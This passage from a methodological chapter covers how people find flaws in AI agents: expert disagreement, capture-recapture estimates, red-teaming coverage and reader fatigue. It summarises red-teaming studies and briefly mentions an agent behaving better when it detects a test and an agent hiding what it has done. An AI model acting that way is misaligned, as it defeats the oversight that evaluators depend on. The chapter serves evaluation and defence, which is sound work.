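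Agreement was much lower when experts could flag as many steps as they liked. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three people with at least five years' experience in AI read 289 runs by groups of agents. They worked independently, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on the right strategy. For each step they considered a cause of failure, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. Of all the steps that anyone flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. Pooled across the three possible pairs of experts, both members of a pair flagged about 31% of the steps that either one flagged.

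In and colleagues argue that this disagreement is informative. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another would also accept writing code first, so the two blame different steps. The researchers keep every flagged step and rank them by how many experts chose each one, so that developers can start with the steps that everyone considers a cause of the failure.

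Ranking flaws by how many reviewers reported them is a sensible way to order repairs, but it is a poor way to decide which findings deserve attention. In Molich's study of the hotel website, many of the issues that only one team reported were serious. An unusual finding may be the most valuable result of adding a second reader.

### Why people report different flaws

When two people list different flaws, they may have looked in different places, recognised different things, or disagreed about what counts as a flaw. Their lists may also differ by chance.

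The usability studies suggest that where people look matters a lot. Sauro and colleagues expect only about 17% agreement when evaluators choose their own methods, tasks and users, compared with an average of 48% when evaluators watch the same sessions. Red-teamers also miss whole areas. Ganguli and colleagues tested models trained partly on computer code, but none of the crowdworkers tried to get them to write harmful programs. When the researchers informally tested the models themselves, they found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

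People who look at the same thing may not recognise the same flaw. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, noticed this while labelling model outputs. An annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. A clearer definition of a flaw would not solve the problem, because the annotator lacks the knowledge to apply it.

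Studies can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because their definitions differ. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the others used an existing one. Wan and colleagues then applied eight automatic evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 replies from two older chat models under one kind of attack. All eight classified 928 replies the same way, almost always as failed attacks. Their results differed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labelled successful attacks.

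Two of the evaluators disagreed about which chat model was more vulnerable. One found that attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the older model and 1.9% against the newer one. The other found 3.5% and 7.7%. The human annotator's figures were 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wan and colleagues trace these gaps to several causes. Some evaluators counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, while others required an output that could plausibly do harm. One evaluator made plain errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the threshold. When one evaluator scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did. The study shows how much results can depend on a definition that many papers never state, but it does not show how much human experts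 differ, because the evaluators were programs and the human labels came from one person.

Human raters have similar trouble with thresholds. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attempts from 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and the person who made the attempt was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the person who made the attempt. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts checked transcripts of cooperating agents for several kinds of error. They agreed least, at 0.398, on whether an agent had made up a specific value, which the paper attributes to the experts applying different thresholds in long transcripts.

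Chance produces more disagreement than one might expect. Suppose that two equally good readers look in the same places and use the same definition, and that each notices any given flaw with probability $p$, independently of the other. Both notice it with probability $p^2$, and at least one does with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. Their expected any-two agreement is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

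If two readers each notice half of the flaws independently, both will have found only a third of the flaws they report between them. Low agreement alone is therefore no evidence that two people have different skills or standards. A team can also use the overlap to estimate how many flaws both readers missed, which is the subject of the next section.

But chance doesn't fully explain the results of In and colleagues. The table compares their three experts with three imaginary readers who are equally likely to notice every flaw. Agreement between any two readers is 31% in both groups.

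| Number of readers who flagged the step | Three experts | Three imaginary readers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 56.1% | 46% |
| Two | 27.8% | 42% |
| Three | 16.2% | 13% |

The experts were unanimous more often than the imaginary readers, but it was also more common for only one of them to flag a step. Some flawed steps must have been easier to spot than others. In many of the cases where only one expert flagged a step, that expert may have expected a different strategy, noticed something subtle, or flagged a step that was fine.

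Because an agent's runs vary, two testers may also have seen it behave differently. A team should give both testers the same saved runs to read before comparing their findings. It could also ask each tester to reread and relabel some runs weeks later. If testers disagree with their own earlier labels almost as often as with each other's, differences between testers explain little of the disagreement.

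### When is disagreement a mistake?

A disagreement about facts usually has a right answer. If two readers disagree about whether the log at step 3 shows failing tests, they can check it. Sometimes, though, the record leaves out what they need. Chen and colleagues examined the runs that Zhang and colleagues had published, which included what the agents wrote but not everything the agents received. They concluded that in at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from these records. Readers who disagree about such a run may both be reasoning well, and a fuller record would help them more than discussion would.

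Other disagreements arise because people apply different rules. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Chen and colleagues ask when the failure became unavoidable, and if another component was supposed to catch the mistake but didn't, they blame that component. Suppose the coding agent in the invented example worked with a second agent that was responsible for checking its repair at step 11 and missed the mistake. The correct answer would be step 4, where the first agent misread the log, under the first rule and step 11 under the second.

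A task may also have several acceptable approaches, such as searching the web or writing code. Asking experts to agree on a single step can then hide useful disagreement. If the user's request doesn't determine which approach is right, the developer may need to decide what the agent should do before anyone can say it made a mistake.

One way to tell these cases apart is to show each reader the other's findings and ask why they didn't report them. A reader who says "I missed that" overlooked the flaw, while one who says "I saw it, but the agent was entitled to do it" is using a different standard. In and colleagues collected reasons for the steps that people flagged, but not for those they passed over, so we can't tell from their data how many of the flaws reported by only one expert were oversights by the other two. Zhang and colleagues' experts discussed the labels they were uncertain about,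 but the researchers don't report how often someone had simply missed something.

Experts can also talk each other out of a correct finding, so it helps to save everyone's original notes. Even complete agreement proves little if everyone relied on the same incomplete record. This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' study, where experts blamed agents for runs that a content filter had crashed.

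## How can a team estimate what it has missed?

A team can roughly estimate how many flaws it has missed from how much its testers' findings overlap. The estimate is usually too low, because testers tend to find the same easy flaws. A team can also keep a list of what it has tested, which shows where it has looked but not what it overlooked there. Most of the evidence on estimates comes from inspections of software documents and usability tests. The studies of language models in this section are about widening the search.

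### Why agents have no equivalent of code coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant behaviours, situations or flaws that a search has reached. For an ordinary program, a tool can record which lines of code ran during testing. If the tests ran 900 of 1,000 lines, the tester knows which 100 to try next. Running a line doesn't prove it is correct, but the list of lines is complete.

There is no such list for an agent. The harness is an ordinary program, so a team can measure how much of its code the tests ran. But the agent's decisions come from the model, which performs much the same calculations whether it is reading a log or booking a flight, so one task can exercise most of the network and still show very little about how the agent will handle the next. Its decisions depend on the text it receives, and nobody can list every possible text.

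Teams instead write their own lists of what they want to test. Each kind of list leaves something out, even if the team tests every entry:

| What the team lists | What it can still miss |
|---|---|
| Harms | Harms nobody thought of, and reasoning errors that happened to do no damage in the test |
| Situations, such as a missing file or conflicting instructions | Situations that cause trouble only in combination |
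| Tools | Cases where the tool works but the agent misreads the result |
| User types | Differences between users of the same type |
| Task lengths | Almost everything about what the task involves |

A team can also easily tick off an entry too soon. For usability testing, Nielsen (2000) recommends at least three people from each distinct group of users, to cover the range of behavior within the group. By the same reasoning, a single run with one imaginary accountant isn't enough to cover accountants as a group.

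Testing every combination is rarely possible. With 10 harms, 20 situations, 8 tools, 5 user types and 4 task lengths, there are 32,000 combinations, and one run of each wouldn't be enough because an agent's behavior varies between runs. A team could instead choose its runs so that every possible pair, such as a particular harm and a particular tool, occurs together at least once, which takes at least 200 runs. Itkonen and colleagues' field study gives this approach some support, since 79% of the failures its testers found needed no more than two conditions to occur.

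What testers find also depends on their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, most of them automated. Some instructions asked for any bad behaviour, and others named a single risk. The researchers then had an AI attacker make 22,500 attempts against five models, changing only the instructions. Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (1.31).

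Feffer and colleagues conclude that what an exercise covers depends largely on how it is designed, and that it cannot rule out harms left out of its instructions. Their experiment used an AI attacker, so it is weaker evidence about people, who may respond differently to wording. It also counted successful attacks rather than distinct flaws.

### Do lists and suggestions widen the search?

A list of skills to test can help testers a great deal, at least with simple systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method in which testers work through language skills such as handling negation or typing errors. In its user study, 18 people had two hours each to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six had no help, six had the list, and six had the list and templates for generating many similar test sentences.

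| Average per person | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants decided for themselves which bugs were worth fixing, but someone who had written none of the tests gave almost identical ratings overall. The list accounted for most of the improvement. However, the researchers had already tested the model and found failures in many of the listed skills, so the list pointed people towards areas that had bugs. A team listing the possible weaknesses of a new agent wouldn't have that advantage.

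CheckList also helped people who knew their system well. A Microsoft team spent about five hours using it on a commercial model they had already tested extensively. The team found many new bugs and thought of skills to test that weren't on the list, such as coping with texts of different lengths.

Organisers can also assign areas to testers instead of letting them choose. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 red-teamers randomly generated instructions. Each set named a rule the chat model should not break and, for some rules, a demographic group. The resulting 8,360 dialogues were spread fairly evenly across these groups, except a few for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people.

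This gave the organisers more control over what people tested, but it did not clearly broaden coverage. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of the STAR dialogues into 20 topics, along with dialogues from two more open-ended exercises and real conversations in which users had flagged a problem. The STAR dialogues clustered about as much as those from the other exercises, but they clustered in the areas the organisers had chosen.

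None of the three exercises fully matched what real users had flagged. Two topics, one covering advice and recommendations and the other software and images, accounted for 44% of the flagged conversations but only 1.3% of the STAR dialogues and less than 1% of the dialogues from each of the other two exercises. Part of this gap was intentional, since red-teamers were looking for harmful answers and users may also flag unhelpful ones. A team can still use this kind of comparison to check its list against real complaints. The comparison doesn't show whether assigning areas works better than letting people choose, because the exercises differed in many other ways.

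A more recent approach has an AI model suggest directions for testing. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a red-teamer describes an imaginary person and a model rewrites test prompts to suit that person. Eleven industry practitioners first tested by hand for about ten minutes, then spent ten minutes with a tool based on fixed categories and 30 minutes with the personas.

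All 11 participants said the personas had produced prompts they wouldn't have thought of, even though they had written the personas themselves. Several found the tool's suggestions useful when they were stuck, though they didn't follow them exactly. Some were more willing to explore sensitive subjects when the persona was someone other than themselves. One said that writing "I" felt too close.

It's unclear whether the personas helped participants find more kinds of flaws. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so practice could explain some of the benefit. Deng and colleagues also don't report how many distinct flaws people found with each method. Participants who wrote more personas had fewer successful attacks (r = −0.68), while those who spent more effort editing the prompts had more (r = 0.79). With 11 people, these figures are very uncertain, and time spent on one activity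 leaves less for the other. One participant thought most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. A team that relies on such personas may cover the model's stereotypes of users rather than the users themselves.

### Estimating from overlap

Even after a wide search, a team doesn't know how many flaws remain. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If most are, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake. Software researchers have borrowed this method, called capture–recapture, by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

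Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with five on both lists. The first tester found a third of the second tester's flaws. If that tester also found a third of all the flaws, there must be 60 in total:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{20\times 15}{5}=60.$$

The two testers have found 30 distinct flaws, so the estimate is that another 30 remain. With an overlap of only five, this is very imprecise. A version by Chapman that corrects for small samples gives

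$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1=\frac{21\times16}{6}-1=55,$$

with a standard error of about 14.

The method assumes that the set of flaws stays the same while both testers search, that they work independently, and that a tester is equally likely to find any flaw, though one tester may be better than the other. The team also has to recognise when two reports describe the same flaw. If it wrongly merged three more pairs of reports, the overlap would rise from five to eight and the estimate would fall to about 38. If it missed two of the five real matches, the estimate would rise to 100.

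*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about tracing references in a computer-checked mathematics project, points out that false reports raise the estimate. If three of the second tester's 15 flaws were not real, and the first tester hadn't reported them, the estimate should have been 48.

Some flaws are almost always harder to find than others, and this usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose an agent has 60 flaws, and two testers each have a 60% chance of finding any of the 30 easy ones and a 2% chance of finding any of the 30 hard ones. On average, each tester will find about 18.6 flaws, and about 10.8 will be on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of about 32 flaws in total. Together the testers have found about 26, so they would conclude that about six remain, when about 34 do.

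Testers who discuss their findings while they search will also find more of the same flaws, which lowers the estimate further. If they specialise, they share fewer findings and the estimate is too high. If one looks only at how the agent uses a web browser and the other only at how it edits files, they may have no flaws in common, and the first formula gives no answer.

The estimate also covers only flaws that both testers could have found. If they read the same 50 saved transcripts, it covers the flaws visible in those transcripts, but not those that would appear only in other situations. If they run the agent themselves, a flaw that appears in one run in a hundred will be hard for both to find, even if it is easy to recognise once seen. A new version of the model may have different flaws, so a team shouldn't combine one tester's list for the old version with another's for the new one.

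### How well the estimates worked in software inspections

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested capture–recapture on inspections of eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight software professionals at NASA had read it to look for them. The researchers combined the readers' results into imaginary teams of different sizes and compared how well several methods estimated the total number of defects.

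Most of the estimates were too low. With two or three readers, no method met the researchers' standard of a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme estimates. The best method for three readers typically gave estimates that were 27% too low. Some methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others came closer on average but were occasionally far off, and one estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number.

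For teams of four or more, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for easy and hard defects and relies heavily on those that only one person found. If $k$ people find $D$ distinct defects, and $f_1$ of these are on only one person's list, its simplest version is

$$\hat N = D + \frac{k-1}{k}\,f_1.$$

If four testers find 40 flaws, 16 of which only one person found, the estimate is 52.

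The known defects were real mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had found later in development. If everyone had missed some defects, the true totals were higher and the estimates were even further below them.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, warn that capture-recapture estimates are too low when the method's assumptions are not met. The review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that there was little practical experience with it. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that earlier tests relied on documents with known defects and that the methods also need testing on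 naturally occurring ones.

A poor estimate may still help a team decide whether to continue. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated pairs of inspectors under 48 sets of conditions. Chapman's version of the capture-recapture estimator led to the best decisions about whether to reinspect a document, and did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. These results come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how hard the defects were to find.

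Asking the inspectors how much they missed may also work. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. As a group, they leaned neither optimistic nor pessimistic, but individual guesses could still have been far off.

Disagreement about what counts as a flaw makes these methods harder to apply to agents. Three experts read failed runs for a study by In and colleagues, and 56% of the flagged steps were flagged by only one of them. The jackknife estimate would be that all three missed another 37 steps for every 100 flagged. But some of that disagreement was about strategy, and the formula counts all of it as evidence of undiscovered flaws. A team should decide which reports it accepts before it estimates how many flaws it has missed.

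### How much does another tester add?

The first few testers usually find many new flaws, and later ones mostly find the same flaws again. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, describe this with a simple curve. If a product has $N$ problems and each tester has a probability $\lambda$ of finding any one of them, then $n$ testers should together find

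$$N\left(1-(1-\lambda)^n\right).$$

The curve fit the data from 11 usability studies well, with an average $\lambda$ of 0.31. At that rate, five testers should find 84% of the problems. But $\lambda$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, depending partly on who was looking. For one telephone banking system, it was 0.21 for people without special training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of system. At these rates, five testers would find 69%, 91% and 99% of the problems, respectively.

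The average also hides differences between flaws. Suppose half of them have $\lambda = 0.6$ and half have $\lambda = 0.02$. The average is still 0.31, but five testers would find only about 54%:

$$\tfrac12(1-0.4^5)+\tfrac12(1-0.98^5)\approx 0.54.$$

| Testers | Found if every flaw has λ = 0.31 | Found if half have 0.6 and half 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |
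| 10 | 98% | 59% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 63% |

In the second case, a team would need nearly 60 testers to find 84% of the flaws. By the fifth tester, it has found almost all the easy flaws but only about a tenth of the hard ones. The team could easily conclude, wrongly, that the search is nearly complete, because almost everything testers report by then is already on the list.

Nielsen and Landauer also use the curve to estimate how many flaws remain. With two testers, this needs only the average number of flaws per tester and the number of different flaws they found between them. For the earlier pair, these are 17.5 and 30, which gives an estimated total of 61 flaws, including those already found. This is almost the same as the 60 from capture–recapture because both methods rely on the overlap between the testers' findings. Both go wrong when some flaws are much harder to find than others.

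One of their own data sets shows how much the assumption matters. Fifteen people tested a set of office programs and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. The curve estimates a total of 166 problems, which leaves 21 to find. The simplest jackknife estimates about 216, which leaves 71. Nobody knows the true number, but it's risky to assume that few problems remain when about half of those found affected only one person.

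### What does finding nothing show?

Suppose a team runs an agent $n$ times on tasks chosen at random from those users bring, and it never fails. If the agent fails with probability $p$ in each run, independently, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

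If an agent completes 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. An agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day could therefore still be failing up to about 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The runs have to be independent. If a team runs each of ten tasks ten times, it has 100 runs but has seen only ten tasks. In the extreme case where each task either always causes the failure or never does, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound is 26% of tasks rather than 3%.

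The team also has to recognise the failures. If its readers recognise 70% of visible failures, as in the experiment by Basili and Selby, then 100 runs in which nobody noticed a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 4.2%. Readers may recognise a much smaller share of subtle errors in long transcripts.

Even with perfect readers, the bound applies only to situations like those in the sample. A bound estimated from a hundred coding tasks with short logs doesn't apply to tasks with long logs. If the agent behaves better when it notices signs of a test, the bound may not hold for real use either. Similarly, *Beyond Accuracy* concludes only that commercial models that passed its basic fairness tests were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

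A red-teamer's attempts are not a random sample of users' tasks, so a team can't use the formula to estimate users' failure rate from 100 attempts that found no failure. If a skilled tester tries hard to provoke a failure and can't, that can be more reassuring than 100 ordinary runs without one. But how reassuring it is depends on what the tester tried, and is hard to quantify.

### Testing the testers with planted flaws

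A team can check how much its testers miss by planting flaws and counting how many they find. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software to a proposal by Mills in 1972. If the team plants $S$ flaws, and the testers find $s$ of these along with $r$ natural ones, the estimated number of natural flaws is

$$\hat N=\frac{rS}{s}.$$

Suppose a team plants ten flaws, and its testers find eight of them along with 12 natural flaws. The testers seem to find 80% of flaws, so the agent should have 15 natural flaws, three of which they missed. This estimate is rough because the team planted only ten flaws. The 95% confidence interval for the share of flaws the testers find runs from 44% to 97%, so the agent could have anywhere from 12 to 27 natural flaws.

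The method works only if planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find, and they may not be. Briand and colleagues cite Musa and colleagues, who argue that planted defects in software are much easier to find than natural ones. If the testers in this example found only 40% of the natural flaws, there are 30 natural flaws in total, and the testers missed 18 instead of three.

Planted flaws in an agent's transcript could be especially easy to spot. Suppose a team takes a successful run and changes one note so the agent seems to misread a log. If the agent then edits the right function anyway, a reader may notice the contradiction without understanding the log. The team can avoid this by restarting the agent from the altered note, so its later steps follow from the mistake. But the agent may notice and correct the error, and the planted mistake will still be one that somebody on the team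 thought of.

A team could also use natural flaws that people have already confirmed, as in the NASA documents. It could keep transcripts of failures that users reported and mix them with new transcripts, without telling the readers which are which. These errors would be real, but users had already noticed them, so the team would learn little about how often its readers miss flaws that users miss too.

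What a team measures also depends on where it plants a flaw. A flaw planted in a saved transcript tests only whether readers recognise it. To find out whether testers can provoke a failure, the team has to change the agent, for example by making one of its tools return outdated results under certain conditions.

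## How do fatigue, rarity and distress affect the search?

People miss more flaws when flaws are rare, and probably also after they have just found one. Long sessions seem to reduce accuracy less than laboratory experiments suggest, as long as people set their own pace. Testing with harmful material can upset testers, but it is unclear whether the distress makes them worse at finding flaws.

Most of the evidence comes from people who search images, such as radiologists. None of the studies of transcript readers discussed here measured how the share of flaws people catch changes over a session. Measuring this would be useful, because labelling failed runs took each of Zhang and colleagues' experts more than 20 hours.

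### Does attention fade during a long session?

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of the double jumps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the problem, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

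Researchers still disagree about what changes. Observers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may become less willing to report one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. If an observer reports a share $H$ of the real signals and a share $F$ of the non-signals, then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the observer tells the two apart. The threshold, $c$, measures how much evidence the observer wants before reporting anything. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses, with no change in sensitivity.

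Klein and Feltmate review a meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell during the task, with an average effect size of 0.71. But people in these experiments often raise almost no false alarms. Since the false-alarm rate $F$ can't fall below zero, a stricter threshold then produces only more misses, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can distort the results but think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

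Mammograms, like transcripts, stay on the screen until the reader has finished with them, whereas Mackworth's signals vanished in a moment. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts who had screened about 1.07 million women in England. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout runs of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. But the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

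In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same trends, so easier cases at the end of each batch can't explain them.

The results were less reassuring in a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, where the number of cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and the number of false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries spent less time searching and adopted a stricter threshold as they went on. This may have reduced detection less among the English readers because they had been calling back many women with only minimal signs of cancer.

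Control over the pace may matter too. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, performance declined over time only when the workload was high. A transcript reader who can pause and reread has some protection, but each of Zhang and colleagues' runs took about 27 minutes of expert time, compared with about half a minute for the typical mammogram. A tired reader may forget what the agent saw 30 steps earlier, and the screening studies couldn't have detected that kind of error.

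### What happens when flaws are rare?

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and a reader flags 90% of the flawed transcripts and 5% of the sound ones. Among 100,000 transcripts, the reader flags 90 of the 100 flawed ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones. The share of flagged transcripts that are really flawed is

$$\frac{0.001\times0.90}{0.001\times0.90+0.999\times0.05}\approx 1.8\%.$$

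The reader raises about 55 false alarms for every real flaw. Someone who keeps finding that their suspicions were wrong will probably start to want stronger evidence before flagging anything, and may stop searching each transcript sooner. The table shows what a stricter threshold costs if the reader's sensitivity stays the same:

| Sound transcripts flagged | Flawed transcripts caught | Flagged transcripts that are flawed |
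|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 30% |

A stricter threshold is often sensible. In this model, the threshold in the first row is the best choice only if missing a flaw is nearly 600 times as bad as raising a false alarm. A team may well think missing a dangerous flaw is that bad, but a reader who has to write up every false alarm may not.

In experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people require much stronger evidence before reporting a target (an effect size of 1.80) but did not reliably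 change their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

The best evidence from professionals at work comes from a hospital in Boston. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

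One condition was ordinary work and the other an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference between them. Gur and colleagues varied the share of diseased cases within a laboratory and found no effect on how well radiologists could tell diseased cases from healthy ones. A later analysis of the same data did find a change in the radiologists' confidence ratings, consistent with a shift in threshold.

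Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. In experiments on identifying abnormal blood cells, neither novices nor experts became significantly stricter without this feedback. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback instead widen a category as its members become rarer. Transcript readers often don't find out whether they were right, so some may start flagging harmless oddities instead of missing real flaws.

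Feedback can still help people stay attentive. In an 18-minute task in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received occasional feedback lost less sensitivity than those who received none. Giving readers feedback after each batch of transcripts might therefore be better than giving it after each transcript. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable threshold shift from feedback after each batch, but their data on this came from a single publication.

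Researchers have struggled to make people better at finding rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted flaws may therefore be more useful for measuring what readers miss than for improving their detection.

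Whether flaws are rare depends on what the reader is looking for. Even successful runs often contain errors that the agent recovered from, so a reader looking for any mistake would find plenty. Someone reading only failed runs also expects to find something wrong. Rarity is a bigger problem for people who monitor ordinary runs for one serious kind of flaw, such as an agent hiding what it has done.

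### Does finding one flaw hide the next?

Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that this can account for up to a third of certain reading errors. After finding something, searchers may stop too early, start looking for more of the same, or have less attention and memory left for anything else. Adamo and colleagues find some support for each explanation.

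A recent experiment gives more support to the idea that people miss things because they stop searching early. In *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), participants tried to find all the faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Sixty people with no training in radiology found 58.3% of the hard-to-see faces when these appeared alone, but only 48.1% when the same picture also contained an easy one. For eighteen radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. When the untrained participants missed the hard face, they searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one and 16.5 seconds if there was no other face to find. Those who stopped soonest after finding an easy face tended to show the largest drop in detection. There were too few radiologists for a precise estimate.

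Looking for longer may not be enough to prevent misses. In one of the studies Adamo and colleagues review, radiologists spent as much time on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, yet missed more. In another, which tracked eye movements, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

Some of the reported effects may come from how researchers calculated them. They often counted only the images in which people found the easy target first. This leaves out cases where the harder target happened to stand out, so the remaining ones look unusually difficult. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) corrected for this in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, and the effect was no longer significant in two of their own data sets. The effect remained after the correction in the forest experiment, where people without radiology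 training found 46.2% of the hard faces after an easy one, compared with an expected 55.4%.

Nobody in these studies was reading text, but a transcript also often contains several flaws. In the invented example from the first section, a reader who notices that the agent ran only its new tests at step 11 may think this explains the failure and never find the misread log at step 4.

Removing the first target once someone has found it has helped in laboratory searches. A tester could do something similar by correcting the first flaw and rerunning the agent. If the agent still fails, the tester has a reason to keep looking.

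### Review order and time pressure

Code reviewers can miss a defect because of where it appears. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed a change spanning five short files. The researchers planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. For one defect, an unchecked boundary case, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If half the reviewers would find it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect, a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong case.

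The change was only about 250 lines long, so fatigue from a long session is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers also spent less time on the last file than on the first.

Position seems to matter less in everyday projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy studied 330,343 multi-file code changes in *Does Order Matter?* (2026). Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in 30th. Reviewers' attention may not explain this small difference, because review tools usually sort files alphabetically, and files with different names may differ in other ways.

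A reader who shuffles the steps of a transcript will lose track of what the agent knew at each step. Varying the order of whole transcripts between readers is easier and would stop the same transcripts from always coming last, but it may not reveal more flaws. In the English screening trial, having the two experts read in opposite orders did not increase the number of cancers found.

Testers who are short of time may not realise how much their work suffers. In *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing*, Salman and Turhan (2018) report two experiments with 87 graduate students. Time pressure significantly affected the share of test cases the students identified correctly, but not how well they thought they had done. After accounting for time pressure and session, students who rated their own performance higher tended to have done worse. Salman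 and Turhan conclude that testers overestimate their performance.

This conflicts with the inspection study that Briand and colleagues cite, in which people's estimates of how much they had found were about right on average. Participants in the two studies answered different questions, and rating one's performance on a general scale may be harder than estimating the percentage of defects found. A team that asks hurried testers whether they have covered enough should still check the answer against a record of what they tested.

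### What does harmful material do to testers?

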